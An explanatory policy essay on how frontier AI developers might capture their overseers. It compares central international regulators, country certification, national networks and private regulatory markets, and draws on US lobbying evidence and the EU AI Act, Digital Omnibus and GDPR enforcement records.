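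If a developer needs access to a market, that market's regulator has a separate veto over the release of its models. Trager and colleagues give the example of EU privacy law, which Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft adopted as company policy to keep their access to Europe, although many American technology companies answer mainly to Ireland's regulator in the EU. Suppose a developer would release a model only if it could sell it in three particular markets out of five. All three regulators would have to approve it, so if each had an independent 10% risk of capture, the chance that captured regulators would let a dangerous model through would be 0.1^3, or 0.1%.

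This veto has serious limits. A developer could sell a restricted version in countries with strict requirements and the full model elsewhere. If it published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, people in countries that had refused the model could still download it. Trager and colleagues point out that someone could use AI to design a biological or chemical agent in one country and release it far away. A developer that kept a powerful model for its own research would not need access to any market. Refusing entry therefore protects a country's consumers fairly well, but it reduces the risk of a catastrophe only if the lost sales discourage the developer from building the model.

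Aviation has an easier version of this problem because a government can physically keep a plane out. In 2015, after a Russia-bound charter flight crashed in the Sinai desert, the United Kingdom stopped flights to and from Sharm el-Sheikh airport. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines if that country does not meet the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. China accepts foreign flight crew licenses only if the issuing country's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's. This conditional mutual recognition is the basis of a proposal for AI.

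### Certifying countries instead of companies

A paper by Trager and colleagues, with two Microsoft employees among its 12 co-authors, proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries. National regulators would continue to license frontier models, the firms that train them and large data centers. The new organization would work with these regulators to set minimum standards, then assess whether each country had written them into law and could enforce them. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, already assesses governments this way, judging them on 11 outcomes.

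Trade restrictions would enforce the certification system. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and they could also stop exporting specialized chips to those countries. Trager and colleagues suggest making these bans a condition of certification, so that punishment would be the default. Governments would then need political will to avoid punishing a violator, whereas under most treaties they need it to punish one. Trager and colleagues cite research finding that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their intended effects, though they accept that software is harder to control than physical goods.

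Certification would weaken the one-approval rule by making a lenient country's approval worth much less. A developer that moved to such a country would lose access to certified markets and perhaps to chips. But certification would not completely remove the rule, because approval from one certified country's regulator could still open all certified markets unless the other countries added their own requirements.

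The benefit therefore depends on how much certification improves the weakest members. If it reduced each member's risk from 10% to 3%, the five-member network would fail with probability 1 − 0.97^5, or about 14%. That is lower than the central body's 20%, even though one member's approval would still be enough.

But the certifier would itself be a central target. If it had the same 20% risk of capture as the central body, and members returned to a 10% risk whenever it failed, the total risk would be 0.8 × 14.1% + 0.2 × 41%, or 19.5%, almost the same as with a central body. If certification cut each member's risk to 1%, the total would fall to about 12%. It could not fall below 8% under these assumptions, because the certifier's capture would contribute that much.

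Capturing a certifier would still gain a developer less than capturing a global licensing authority. A captured certifier could overlook a country's weak regulation, but the developer would also need a national regulator to approve its model. It would therefore have to capture a regulator too, unless some country's regulator was already lenient.

Blocking is the more worrying use of a captured certifier. Refusing to certify one country could cut off all its developers at once, and the other members would have to join the trade ban to keep their own certificates. This power would probably be more useful to a dominant state than to a company. Trager and colleagues recognize the danger and want a board that includes technical experts, civil society and states with and without frontier AI. They also acknowledge that powerful states' interests diverge more over AI than over nuclear power or aviation.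 If a key state left, others might follow, so even threatening to leave would give a state with a large market considerable influence over the certifier.

The objection would be stronger if countries that couldn't afford a specialist regulator could ask the organization to monitor their companies for them. Trager and colleagues expect that this option might make those countries cheaper to certify. But the organization would be judging a system in which its own staff did the monitoring, which gives up some of the protection that Laffont and Martimort found in separating tasks. A separate inspection service would avoid this conflict, at some extra cost.

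Governments could also keep the right to run their own checks. The Federal Aviation Administration assesses foreign aviation authorities alongside ICAO's audits, and Trager and colleagues would allow countries to do the same for AI. A captured certifier could then not guarantee a lenient country access to every market. The American authorities, for example, could refuse AI products from a wrongly certified country, though they could also use that power to shut out a competitor of an American developer.

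## How do leading AI developers gain influence over those who oversee them?

The earlier examples used invented risks of capture. The real risks would depend on what developers can do to influence an overseer. Most of the evidence on this comes from national politics, especially in Washington.

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) is an early systematic study of this question. In January and February 2024, Wei, Ezell and their colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts from government, universities and civil society, most of them in the United States. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. They showed the interviewees a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

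| Channel | Interviews that named it | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies shape which problems officials discuss and which solutions look normal |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists and executives put their case at meetings, panels and dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund or equip the researchers whom officials consult |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold facts or release only flattering ones |
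| Status | 7 | Officials defer to industry engineers and admire well-known executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies influence the press, and the press influences officials |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Companies and investors give money or prestige to politicians |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Companies delay the work of standards bodies |
| Information overload | 1 | Companies send officials more material than they can assess |

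These counts reflect what the experts noticed, which may differ from what works best. Wei and colleagues also define capture more loosely than Carpenter and Moss. Industry influence must lead to a policy outcome against the public interest, but their definition doesn't require proof of intent. Even so, most interviewees did not think American AI policy amounted to capture, though many worried about the amount of industry influence.

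A later study, *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, looked for 27 patterns of corporate capture in 100 articles about the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and three global AI summits. It found 249 cases. This suggests that companies tried to exert influence in many ways, but a case can fit a pattern even if no policy changed.

### Money and the agenda

The number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and industry hired 85% of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. One interviewee said that elected officials feel they have to meet lobbyists because refusing looks like a snub. Trade associations add to lobbyists' influence by presenting a position as an industry consensus, although their largest members may have the most say in it.

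Campaign money can also serve as a warning to elected officials. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced in 2023 that it would back candidates who shared its views and oppose those who would "kill America's advanced technological future". One expert said many elected officials understood this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

National overseers are more exposed to campaign money than a central body would be, because politicians who need that money set their budgets and powers. The head of an international agency doesn't run for office. Campaign money could still influence a central body through the governments that fund it and vote in it, so a body that depended heavily on one country would be nearly as exposed as that country's own regulator. Lobbying spending in Brussels is a better guide to how much ordinary lobbying a central body would attract.

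Agenda-setting costs less than campaigning and is harder to see. Interviewees described companies citing an AI arms race to argue against regulation, or presenting safety and innovation as opposites. Companies also steer attention towards certain harms. One AI ethics researcher complained that a focus on generated text and images meant police and military uses of AI were largely ignored.

Developers can also publish a framework before governments have one. Several interviewees worried that company policies, such as Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, would set the agenda for regulation. A former congressional staffer added that companies like to argue over technical details, where they have better data than anyone else. Wei and colleagues accept that self-regulation can often be beneficial, so a government that copies a company's framework is not necessarily making a mistake.

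A central body has one agenda, so a developer that shaped it would shape the rules everywhere. A network of regulators would resist this influence better if at least one member started from a different question. But small regulators are short of staff and have good reason to borrow a ready-made framework, and if they all borrow the same one, they will all start from the same question.

### Evidence and access to models

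Overseers can learn many facts about a model only from the company that built it. Interviewees noted that OpenAI published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, while other developers still released such data. They also described companies answering official questions slowly and publicizing their best examples of responsible use. According to Ball, regulators in complex technical fields find it hard not to defer to firms that know far more than they do, even when nobody is corrupt.

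*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) adds that technology itself can be a means of influence. It uses legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between avoiding existing law and changing future law. End-to-end encryption can help a company avoid costs under existing law, because a company that cannot read its users' messages is spared many official requests to hand them over.

Safety evaluations can help developers influence future law. Developers point out that the science of testing AI is young, and conclude that governments should help it mature before legislating. Meanwhile, the companies' own tests become the accepted evidence of safety, and voluntary commitments start to look like an adequate substitute for law. Yew and Judge quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in 2024 about a California bill that the field's immaturity was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively,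 too early".

Yew and Judge do not argue that these technologies fail to protect people. The advice may also have been right, since a badly designed test is hard to remove once it is written into law. A developer's actions as the science improves are better evidence of its sincerity. By November 2026, Amodei was asking for mandatory risk assessments, which is consistent with his earlier position having been sincere.

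A central body could hire more specialists to check what companies tell it. Regulators in a network can share what companies tell them, so a developer that gives two of them different accounts risks being caught. If they don't share this information, the network is probably more exposed to capture than a central body, because each regulator has fewer experts to check the same company's claims.

Testers also need access to the models, which developers can withhold unless the law requires them to provide it. The Trump administration showed developers a framework under which they may voluntarily submit new models to the government up to 30 days before release, according to an Axios report that Techdirt quotes. An agency that depends on voluntary access has a reason not to publish findings that would embarrass a developer.

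In a network of national testing institutes, a developer could give early access to the friendliest institute and make the others wait. The institutes may also share evaluators and access terms, which would make them easier to influence together. A central body would prevent this favoritism, but if it had no legal right to test, one refusal by a developer would leave the whole world without an official evaluation. The legal right to test probably matters more than the number of overseers.

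### Researchers, staff and shared outlook

Universities rarely have enough computing power to study the largest models, so academics often depend on companies for it. One expert told Wei and colleagues that this favors research useful to whoever owns the computers. Companies can also fund professorships, leave from teaching and university partnerships. They can make views they agree with more prominent without changing anyone's mind, by supporting people who already hold those views.

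A network offers little protection here, because its members would consult many of the same academics as a central body and attend the same conferences. Public money for independent research would help under either arrangement.

Hiring can influence officials before anyone changes jobs, since a regulator who hopes to work for a developer may not want to upset it. The experts disagreed about how much this already mattered, but several expected it to matter more once governments had rules to enforce. One predicted that industry would be eager to hire whoever wrote the first AI rules. Two mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official and critic of the technology industry, who co-founded the French developer Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the AI Act that would have exempted it. Companies can also gain influence by paying for technical posts inside government.

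Developers could probably gain influence more easily by hiring staff from national institutes than from a central body, because there are more institutes and many are close to a developer's offices. A central body could also impose one waiting period on all departing staff, whereas each government in a network would decide how strict its own should be. But a central body would have a few powerful senior posts, so a single compromised appointment would matter more.

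Developers also gain influence when officials come to share their outlook, and this is the hardest channel to regulate. Interviewees said that some executives who oppose regulation dismiss outside experts as out of date and claim that people who really build AI are not afraid of it. Officials may also want to be close to "the cool tech CEO", as one expert put it. In Europe, lobbyists appealed to national pride to get better terms for local companies. That appeal should work less well on an international secretariat, but the secretariat's staff, who would share a single culture, could adopt the industry's assumptions and apply them everywhere.

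Admiration can also fade. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) found that by October 2026 Washington was losing patience with AI leaders and increasingly saw them as a political liability. Influence through admiration was therefore probably weaker than when Wei and colleagues held their interviews.

### Does capture make AI rules too strict or too weak?

Critics of AI regulation often argue that safety rules serve established companies. One version of this argument uses the economic theory of "Bootleggers and Baptists", named after two groups that gained from bans on Sunday alcohol sales. The Baptists objected to the sales on moral grounds, and the bootleggers benefited because their legal competitors had to close. The R Street Institute casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists, which would make the developers the bootleggers.

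David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, called it regulatory capture when Amodei (2026) proposed principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026). The plan includes mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators placed inside companies. Under the plan, the government could block training or releases, and a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

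Amodei warned that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). He also listed steps that Anthropic had already taken voluntarily towards the principles he proposed. This may show good faith, but it also fits a motive described by one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees, who said that a large company may want its existing practices made law so that competitors have to pay for them too.

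The waiting period is harder to explain as self-interest. It would slow Anthropic along with its closest rivals, and any developer outside the rules could use the time to catch up. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also asked for strict limits on the same day. Their agreement makes it less likely that Anthropic alone would gain, but all three companies would benefit from rules that kept out newcomers.

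The plan does not meet the Carpenter and Moss test for capture because no policy has changed. So far, the episode amounts to open lobbying, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Sacks has a policy preference of his own, favoring product liability over an approval system (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Wei and colleagues caution that accusations of capture can also serve the accusers' interests.

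Most of the experts interviewed feared weak regulation or none, and only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors. One of the three thought developers weren't seeking barriers to competitors because their products were not yet commercially successful. That reason had weakened by September 2026, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Another said that training runs costing a billion dollars already kept newcomers out, which still seems a strong point at the frontier.

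Industry opposition to California's Senate Bill 1047 supports the fear that rules will be weak. The bill would have required basic documentation and review from the largest developers for a narrow class of advanced models, and large parts of the industry fought it, according to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that supported regulation in public were much less supportive in private.

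### The White House commitment

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies promised internal controls on their models, an independent external auditor to assess those controls, and a board committee at each company to review the results. Trump described the commitments as "morally binding", but nobody had announced a way to enforce them, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 2026).

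Critics objected to the vague language and the trust in self-policing. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research center on the internet and society, said only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, replied to reporters that "this is a start", and Amodei said that ways to address the risks were still under discussion. According to the text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

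*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) noted that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised to. Capture that loosens rules would look like this, with a standard that describes existing practice. But Trump had said earlier the same day that he would "never stifle" the technology, so the government may have agreed to a voluntary accord without any pressure from the companies. At least one signatory, Amodei, was also publicly calling for a slowdown.

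The public record doesn't show that the companies caused the weakness, so it doesn't establish capture here either. The plan for supervising the agreement is more worrying. Trump said he would consult industry before choosing someone to oversee it, which could give the companies influence over their own overseer.

### The leaked Anthropic bill

The fullest evidence of a developer trying to write its own rules appeared on 16 October 2026, when Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Anthropic's bill would require no license for evaluators, let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and override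 some state laws.

Sacks, by contrast, thought the draft covered too many companies. It would treat a model as frontier if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

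Both criticisms could be correct, since duties that Anthropic could easily meet might still burden smaller companies above the threshold. Ball had warned in 2025 that the frontier moves so quickly that a fixed threshold set to cover today's leaders will later include smaller firms that may be unable to comply. He would regulate companies instead of individual models.

Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite that part. This answers only one of the objections. Under the Carpenter and Moss test, the draft is strong evidence of intent and effort, which are usually the hardest parts to prove. It is still only lobbying, because Congress has not passed it. If Congress adopted the draft instead of the stronger bill, the accusation of capture would become much more serious, and critics could measure the shift against the stronger bill.

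### Private overseers and the lesson from finance

Ball thinks a central government regulator is the wrong answer to these problems. He objects that government would have a monopoly on oversight, and people rarely trust a monopoly to supply anything else of similar value. He adds that public agencies adopt new technology slowly and that Congress may not fund them properly. The American office that enforces export controls on AI chips is underfunded and uses outdated computer systems, even though it has bipartisan support.

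Ball proposes instead a system of competing private bodies that developers could choose whether to join. A developer that met its body's standards would receive protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. The bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and how they check compliance. Ball also expects companies to share sensitive safety information more readily with a neutral private body than with a regulator that might use it against them.

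*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposed an international version of the idea, global regulatory markets, because AI operates across borders and public regulators move too slowly. Jack Clark worked at OpenAI at the time, so a developer's employee was helping to design the system that would oversee developers, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

The main difficulty is that the regulated company would choose its overseer, so one body's approval would be enough to earn legal protection. Credit ratings worked similarly before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that sold mortgage securities paid private agencies to rate them, and could switch to another agency. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities that the agency Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The commission blamed flawed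 models, pressure from the firms that paid for ratings and the drive for market share, among other causes.

Competition among the agencies did not protect investors, because the agencies were competing for the banks' business. Ball's proposal differs in that government would supervise the private bodies and there would be safeguards against a race to the bottom. Philanthropic money could also reduce the bodies' dependence on developers' fees. These differences would help, but a body that needed developers to join would still have a reason to please them, regardless of who funded it.

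Giving oversight to a single self-regulatory body would not remove the problem. The National Association of Securities Dealers was responsible for policing the dealers who set prices on Nasdaq. In 1996 the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that those dealers had gained undue influence over the association, and that it had failed to act properly against their anticompetitive pricing. Earlier that year, the association had moved its regulatory work into a separate subsidiary after a review committee recommended changes.

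## What does lobbying in the European Union show about a supranational regulator?

The European Union is the closest existing example of a supranational AI regulator. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, binds 27 countries, and one office in Brussels supervises the companies that build the most capable models. The EU is an imperfect model for a global body because its members share courts and an elected parliament that no world organization has. But nearly every leading developer wants to sell in Europe, so the EU's record is a good guide to what developers do when one decision covers many countries.

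The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws, and the elected European Parliament and the Council of national ministers amend and adopt them. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, such as those used in chatbots. National authorities supervise most other AI, including "high-risk" systems used in areas such as hiring and credit.

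Amendments that took effect in July 2026 gave more power to the EU's central AI Office. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Office now has sole supervision of AI systems built on a general-purpose model when both come from the same company or group, and of AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. It can also inspect companies remotely or on site. National authorities kept responsibility for areas such as policing, border control, courts and finance, according to Reed Smith's *Sweet and sour changes to the EU AI Act almost finalized*.

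The AI Office is part of the European Commission rather than an independent agency. The Commission also proposes laws and negotiates trade agreements, so a company or government that fails to persuade the office can try the office's superiors, who can bargain over those matters too.

### Counting money and meetings

Digital companies and their associations declared spending €97 million on EU lobbying in 2021, €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025 (Agence Europe, *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*, 2025). Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two campaign groups that oppose corporate influence, compiled the figures. The 2025 total came from 733 organizations (TechCentral.ie, 2025). They employed the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists, more than the European Parliament's 720 members (*Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure*).

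Ten organizations, including Meta, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and Google, spent €49 million, about a third of the 2025 total. Kroet reports in *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* that the comparable figure two years earlier was €40 million, or 35% of the total. Spending was concentrated, but the rest of the sector increased its spending nearly twice as fast as the largest firms.

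The figures come from the EU's transparency register, where lobbyists declare their own spending in bands, such as €100,000 to €199,999. The campaign groups counted the bottom of each band, except in the lowest one, where they used the midpoint. This method tends to understate the total, but some entries in the register are too high. After the two groups complained about suspicious entries from all industries in 2025, corrections removed about €45 million of declared spending and added only €2.45 million. The upward trend is probably real, but the exact totals are not very reliable.

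LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) gives a newer figure of €73 million, but this covers only the 23 technology companies and associations that declared at least €1 million each, so it doesn't show that spending halved. Their combined spending had risen by 58% since 2020, and Amazon's by €7.25 million, to €9 million. With the same cut-off, the finance industry declared €66.75 million, so technology's lead is fairly small. The technology total also includes lobbying on matters other than AI, such as online advertising and app stores.

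*Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU* (Andersen, 2026) reports a *Financial Times* count of meetings with members of the European Parliament and the Commission after the June 2024 election. Google had 302, Apple 257 and Amazon 239, more than any individual European company. The newspaper called its figures estimates because the records contained errors and gaps. Members of the Parliament had also held about 29,000 meetings with organizations that were not in the register.

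Frontier developers also have good access to the European Commission. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the American companies that met with it most often between 2025 and September 2026, according to *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm* (Kitson, 2026).

However, the number of meetings is a poor measure of influence. The environmental groups WWF and Transport & Environment had 431 and 410 meetings while Google had 302 in the same period, but Andersen reports that such groups struggled to stop several changes to EU climate policy.

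### How often business gets its way

In *Interest group success in the European Union*, Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015) tested whether business usually wins in Brussels. They interviewed the officials responsible for 70 laws that the Commission had proposed between 2008 and 2010. The officials identified 112 disputed issues and described the positions of 1,043 companies, associations and other groups. For each issue, they used a scale from 0 to 100 to place every group's preferred policy, the final outcome and the policy that would have applied if no law had passed.

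The study measured a group's success as |x − R| − |x − O|, where x is the policy the group wanted, R the policy without a new law and O the outcome. A positive score means the law moved policy closer to what the group wanted. In a dispute over tire noise, manufacturers wanted no tighter limits, so x and R were both 0. The outcome was about 75, so they scored about −75. Environmental groups wanted the strictest limit, at 100, and scored about 100 − 25, or 75.

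Across all the issues, 39% of business groups gained and 44% lost. Among citizen groups, which campaign for causes unrelated to their members' jobs, 65% gained and 12% lost. Business did better on issues that caused little conflict between groups. It also did better where the Parliament could only give an opinion (an average score of 23.6) than where the Parliament shared the power to legislate (−2.6).

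This is good evidence against assuming that the biggest spenders control a central lawmaker. It also suggests that an elected chamber with real power protects the public, and most proposals for a global AI body don't include one. But Dür and colleagues did not claim to measure influence. They measured success, which can come from luck. They also studied only proposals that the Commission had published, and business may have been better at keeping unwelcome proposals from appearing. The same researchers discuss this objection in *From REACH to the Regulation of Financial Services*.

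Klüver's *Lobbying in the European Union* (2013) covered 56 issues and 2,696 interest groups. It found that success depended less on individual lobbyists than on the combined information, public support and economic power of everyone on the same side. Dür and colleagues note that Klüver did not find that the type of group mattered, so the two studies' findings differ on whether business is at a disadvantage.

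Klüver's result gives a company a reason to make its coalition look broad. In September 2024 Meta coordinated an open letter under the name "EU needs AI", presented as the view of European businesses. According to LobbyControl, at least a third of the letter's supporters worked for Meta, received money from it or partnered closely with it.

The older findings may also be a poor guide to the present. Between 2008 and 2010, the Commission was mostly proposing new regulation, and business was mostly defending the status quo. Dür and colleagues argued that the Commission wants its proposals to pass, which gives an advantage to whoever favors change. If the Commission proposes to loosen a law, business favors change and, by the same reasoning, should win more often.

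### Rules for general-purpose models

The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, contained almost nothing on general-purpose models. In 2022, OpenAI told EU officials that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system. After ChatGPT became popular, the Parliament voted in June 2023 for specific duties on developers of general-purpose models. That November, the governments of France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers follow codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. France had a promising developer to protect in Mistral, and Germany had one in Aleph Alpha.

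The final law fell between these positions. It did not classify general-purpose models as high-risk by default, which was what OpenAI had wanted. But their developers have binding duties, including documenting their models and publishing a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test them for serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers that publish their models' weights are exempt from some duties, except for the most capable models.

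The details went into a Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they comply. Independent experts drafted it with comments from nearly 1,000 participants. The large developers also had separate workshops with the drafters, and campaign groups objected to this as privileged access.

The content moved partly in industry's direction. An early draft required developers of the most capable models to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, but a later draft made this optional. The final version of July 2025 named four risks that these developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also kept a requirement for outside evaluation in many cases.

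OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went further than the law, which Meta must still obey. Meta declares more EU lobbying spending than any other technology company, so its refusal suggests that this spending did not get it the text it wanted.

### A late standard as a reason for delay

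The Commission asked two private European standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the technical rules for high-risk systems. Their joint committee, JTC 21, decides questions such as how a company should manage risks or measure accuracy. Regulators must presume that a company complies with the matching parts of the law if it follows a standard that the Commission has accepted, so the committee decides much of what the law means in practice.

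Experts join the committee through national standards bodies, and their employers usually pay for their time. Corporate Europe Observatory found in early 2025 that more than half of the members it could identify worked for companies or consultancies. Companies employ many of the people who know how these systems work, so this doesn't prove capture. But few public-interest groups can pay an engineer to attend technical meetings for years.

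The committee missed its 2025 deadline. Orrick says problems with the standards contributed to the later delay to the high-risk rules. The trade associations CCIA and DigitalEurope had already asked for the duties to start at least 12 months after the standards were ready. Companies that wanted a delay, some of which had employees on the committee, therefore had a reason to let it work slowly.

There is no public evidence that any company acted on this incentive, and many businesses wanted the standards early so that they could prepare. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues described companies delaying standards bodies, but not this one in particular. Whatever caused the delay, the design is a problem because a regulator that makes its rules depend on a committee full of the companies it regulates gives those companies a way to postpone the rules.

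### What companies gained and lost in the Digital Omnibus

Kroet reports that in October 2025 the Commission was still saying it was not considering a pause in the AI Act. A month later it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to its AI and data protection laws. LobbyControl reports that the Commission held five workshops while preparing the package, and that 114 of the 138 attendees were companies and nine were civil society organizations.

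Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compared the Digital Omnibus proposals with what companies had requested. The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* found that seven of the eight main changes closely matched industry positions. The Parliament and the Council rewrote parts of the AI proposals before adopting them.

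| Industry request | Commission proposal, November 2025 | Law in force from July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start high-risk duties at least 12 months after standards are ready | Link the start to the standards, with a latest date | Fixed start on 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products |
| Stop registering systems that their makers judge not to be high-risk | Stop registering them | Registration stays, but companies provide less information |
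| Allow sensitive personal data for correcting bias in all AI systems | Allow it where necessary | Allowed under a stricter test of necessity |
| Pause the whole AI Act | Leave the main dates for general-purpose models unchanged | Enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 |

The largest gain for companies was the delay, which can exempt some systems from the high-risk duties as well as postpone them for others. According to Orrick, a system already on the market before the new deadline has to meet those duties only if its maker later changes it substantially. A company could launch a system for screening job applicants in November 2027 and avoid the duties for as long as it made no major changes. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

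Industry's clearest loss was on registration. PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut* describes this as one of two provisions that legislators tightened again. Legislators also banned AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent. The Parliament passed the result by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

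The delay comes closer to meeting the Carpenter and Moss test than the earlier American examples, because policy did change. If the 2024 law is the measure of the public interest, the delay moved policy away from it. The companies openly lobbied for this change, but it remains unproven that their lobbying caused it. There are other possible explanations. The standards really were late, the Trump administration was pressing for weaker rules, and the Commission had its own program to make Europe more competitive, following a September 2024 report by Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank. Matching texts show that the Commission and industry agreed, but not that one persuaded the other.

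It is also hard to tell whether the changes serve the public interest. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* criticizes the Commission for proposing them without a comprehensive assessment of their effects. It warns that looser rules could strengthen the foreign technology companies that already dominate the market. But enforcing duties before anyone had explained how to meet them might not have protected people either.

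Legislators were still debating the data protection half of the package in late 2026. The Commission had proposed a narrower definition of personal data, which would have left more information outside the law. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) reports that the Council decided in October to keep the existing definition. But it supported making it easier to train AI on personal data, which *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) criticizes as a loss for privacy.

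Svenskt Näringsliv, a Swedish business federation, also criticized the Council's position as a step in completely the wrong direction (*Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*). By December the Parliament's talks had paused because its largest political group was divided, according to the federation's *Digital Omnibus*.

### Irish-led enforcement and Commission enforcement

The EU has tried both a network and a central body to oversee large technology companies. Its data protection law, the GDPR, has applied since 2018 and leaves enforcement to national authorities. A company that operates across Europe deals mainly with the authority in the country where it has its European headquarters. For Meta, Google, Apple and TikTok, that country is Ireland.

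By the end of 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission had imposed more than a dozen fines on large platforms, worth about €4 billion, most of which the companies were contesting in court. A fully captured regulator would be unlikely to impose fines on this scale, but Ireland did not propose some of the largest ones. When other national authorities object to a draft decision and cannot agree with the lead authority, a board of all the authorities settles the dispute by vote.

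Ireland's regulator proposed fining WhatsApp €30 million to €50 million. The board told it to reconsider, and the fine in 2021 was €225 million. In 2023, the regulator wanted to order Meta to stop sending Europeans' data to the United States, but without a fine. The board insisted on one, and Meta was fined €1.2 billion, about 30% of Ireland's total.

A company that had won over the Irish regulator would still have faced the others, because the board made disputed cases work more like majority decisions. Without it, data protection would have been close to a one-approval network, in which Ireland's leniency decided the matter for everyone. But the board could act only after Ireland had produced a draft decision, so it could do little about slow investigations.

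Ireland has reasons to be gentle with the companies, which bring it jobs and a large share of its tax revenue. In 2025 its government also appointed a former Meta lobbyist, Niamh Sweeney, as one of its three data protection commissioners. The appointment is a reasonable cause for concern, but it doesn't show that companies caused the earlier leniency. Limited staff and fear of losing in court could also explain it.

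In later laws, the EU gave the Commission the main responsibility for overseeing the largest companies. The Digital Services Act covers harmful content and other risks on very large platforms. The Digital Markets Act restricts how dominant companies treat competitors and customers.

| | Data protection, with Ireland leading | Digital Services and Digital Markets Acts, under the Commission |
|---|---|---|
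| Duties began | May 2018 | August 2023 and March 2024 |
| Fines on large platforms by the end of 2025 | More than a dozen, about €4 billion | Three, totaling €820 million |
| Highest possible fine, as a share of worldwide turnover | 4% | 6% and 10% |
| Length of well-known cases | WhatsApp, 33 months | Apple and Meta, 13 months; X, 24 months |

The Commission's three fines were €500 million for Apple, €200 million for Meta and €120 million for X. It had also opened about a dozen formal investigations under the Digital Services Act. The Commission was faster in these cases, but its fines were far below the legal maximum. The totals show that centralizing enforcement did not quickly produce heavier penalties, though they are not directly comparable because the laws differ and the Commission had much less time.

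The Commission faced a different kind of pressure than Ireland did. In March 2026 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, intervened to postpone a €1 billion fine for Google under the Digital Markets Act. LobbyControl says the reported reason was to avoid American retaliation. In data protection, the other national authorities could overrule Ireland when it was too lenient, but no similar body could overrule the Commission's president.

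A single postponement is weak evidence, and protecting European exporters from tariffs could be in the public interest. But the decision had nothing to do with whether Google had broken the law. The AI Office has the same superiors. It is too early to know whether it will face similar interventions, because its enforcement powers over general-purpose models are only a few months old.
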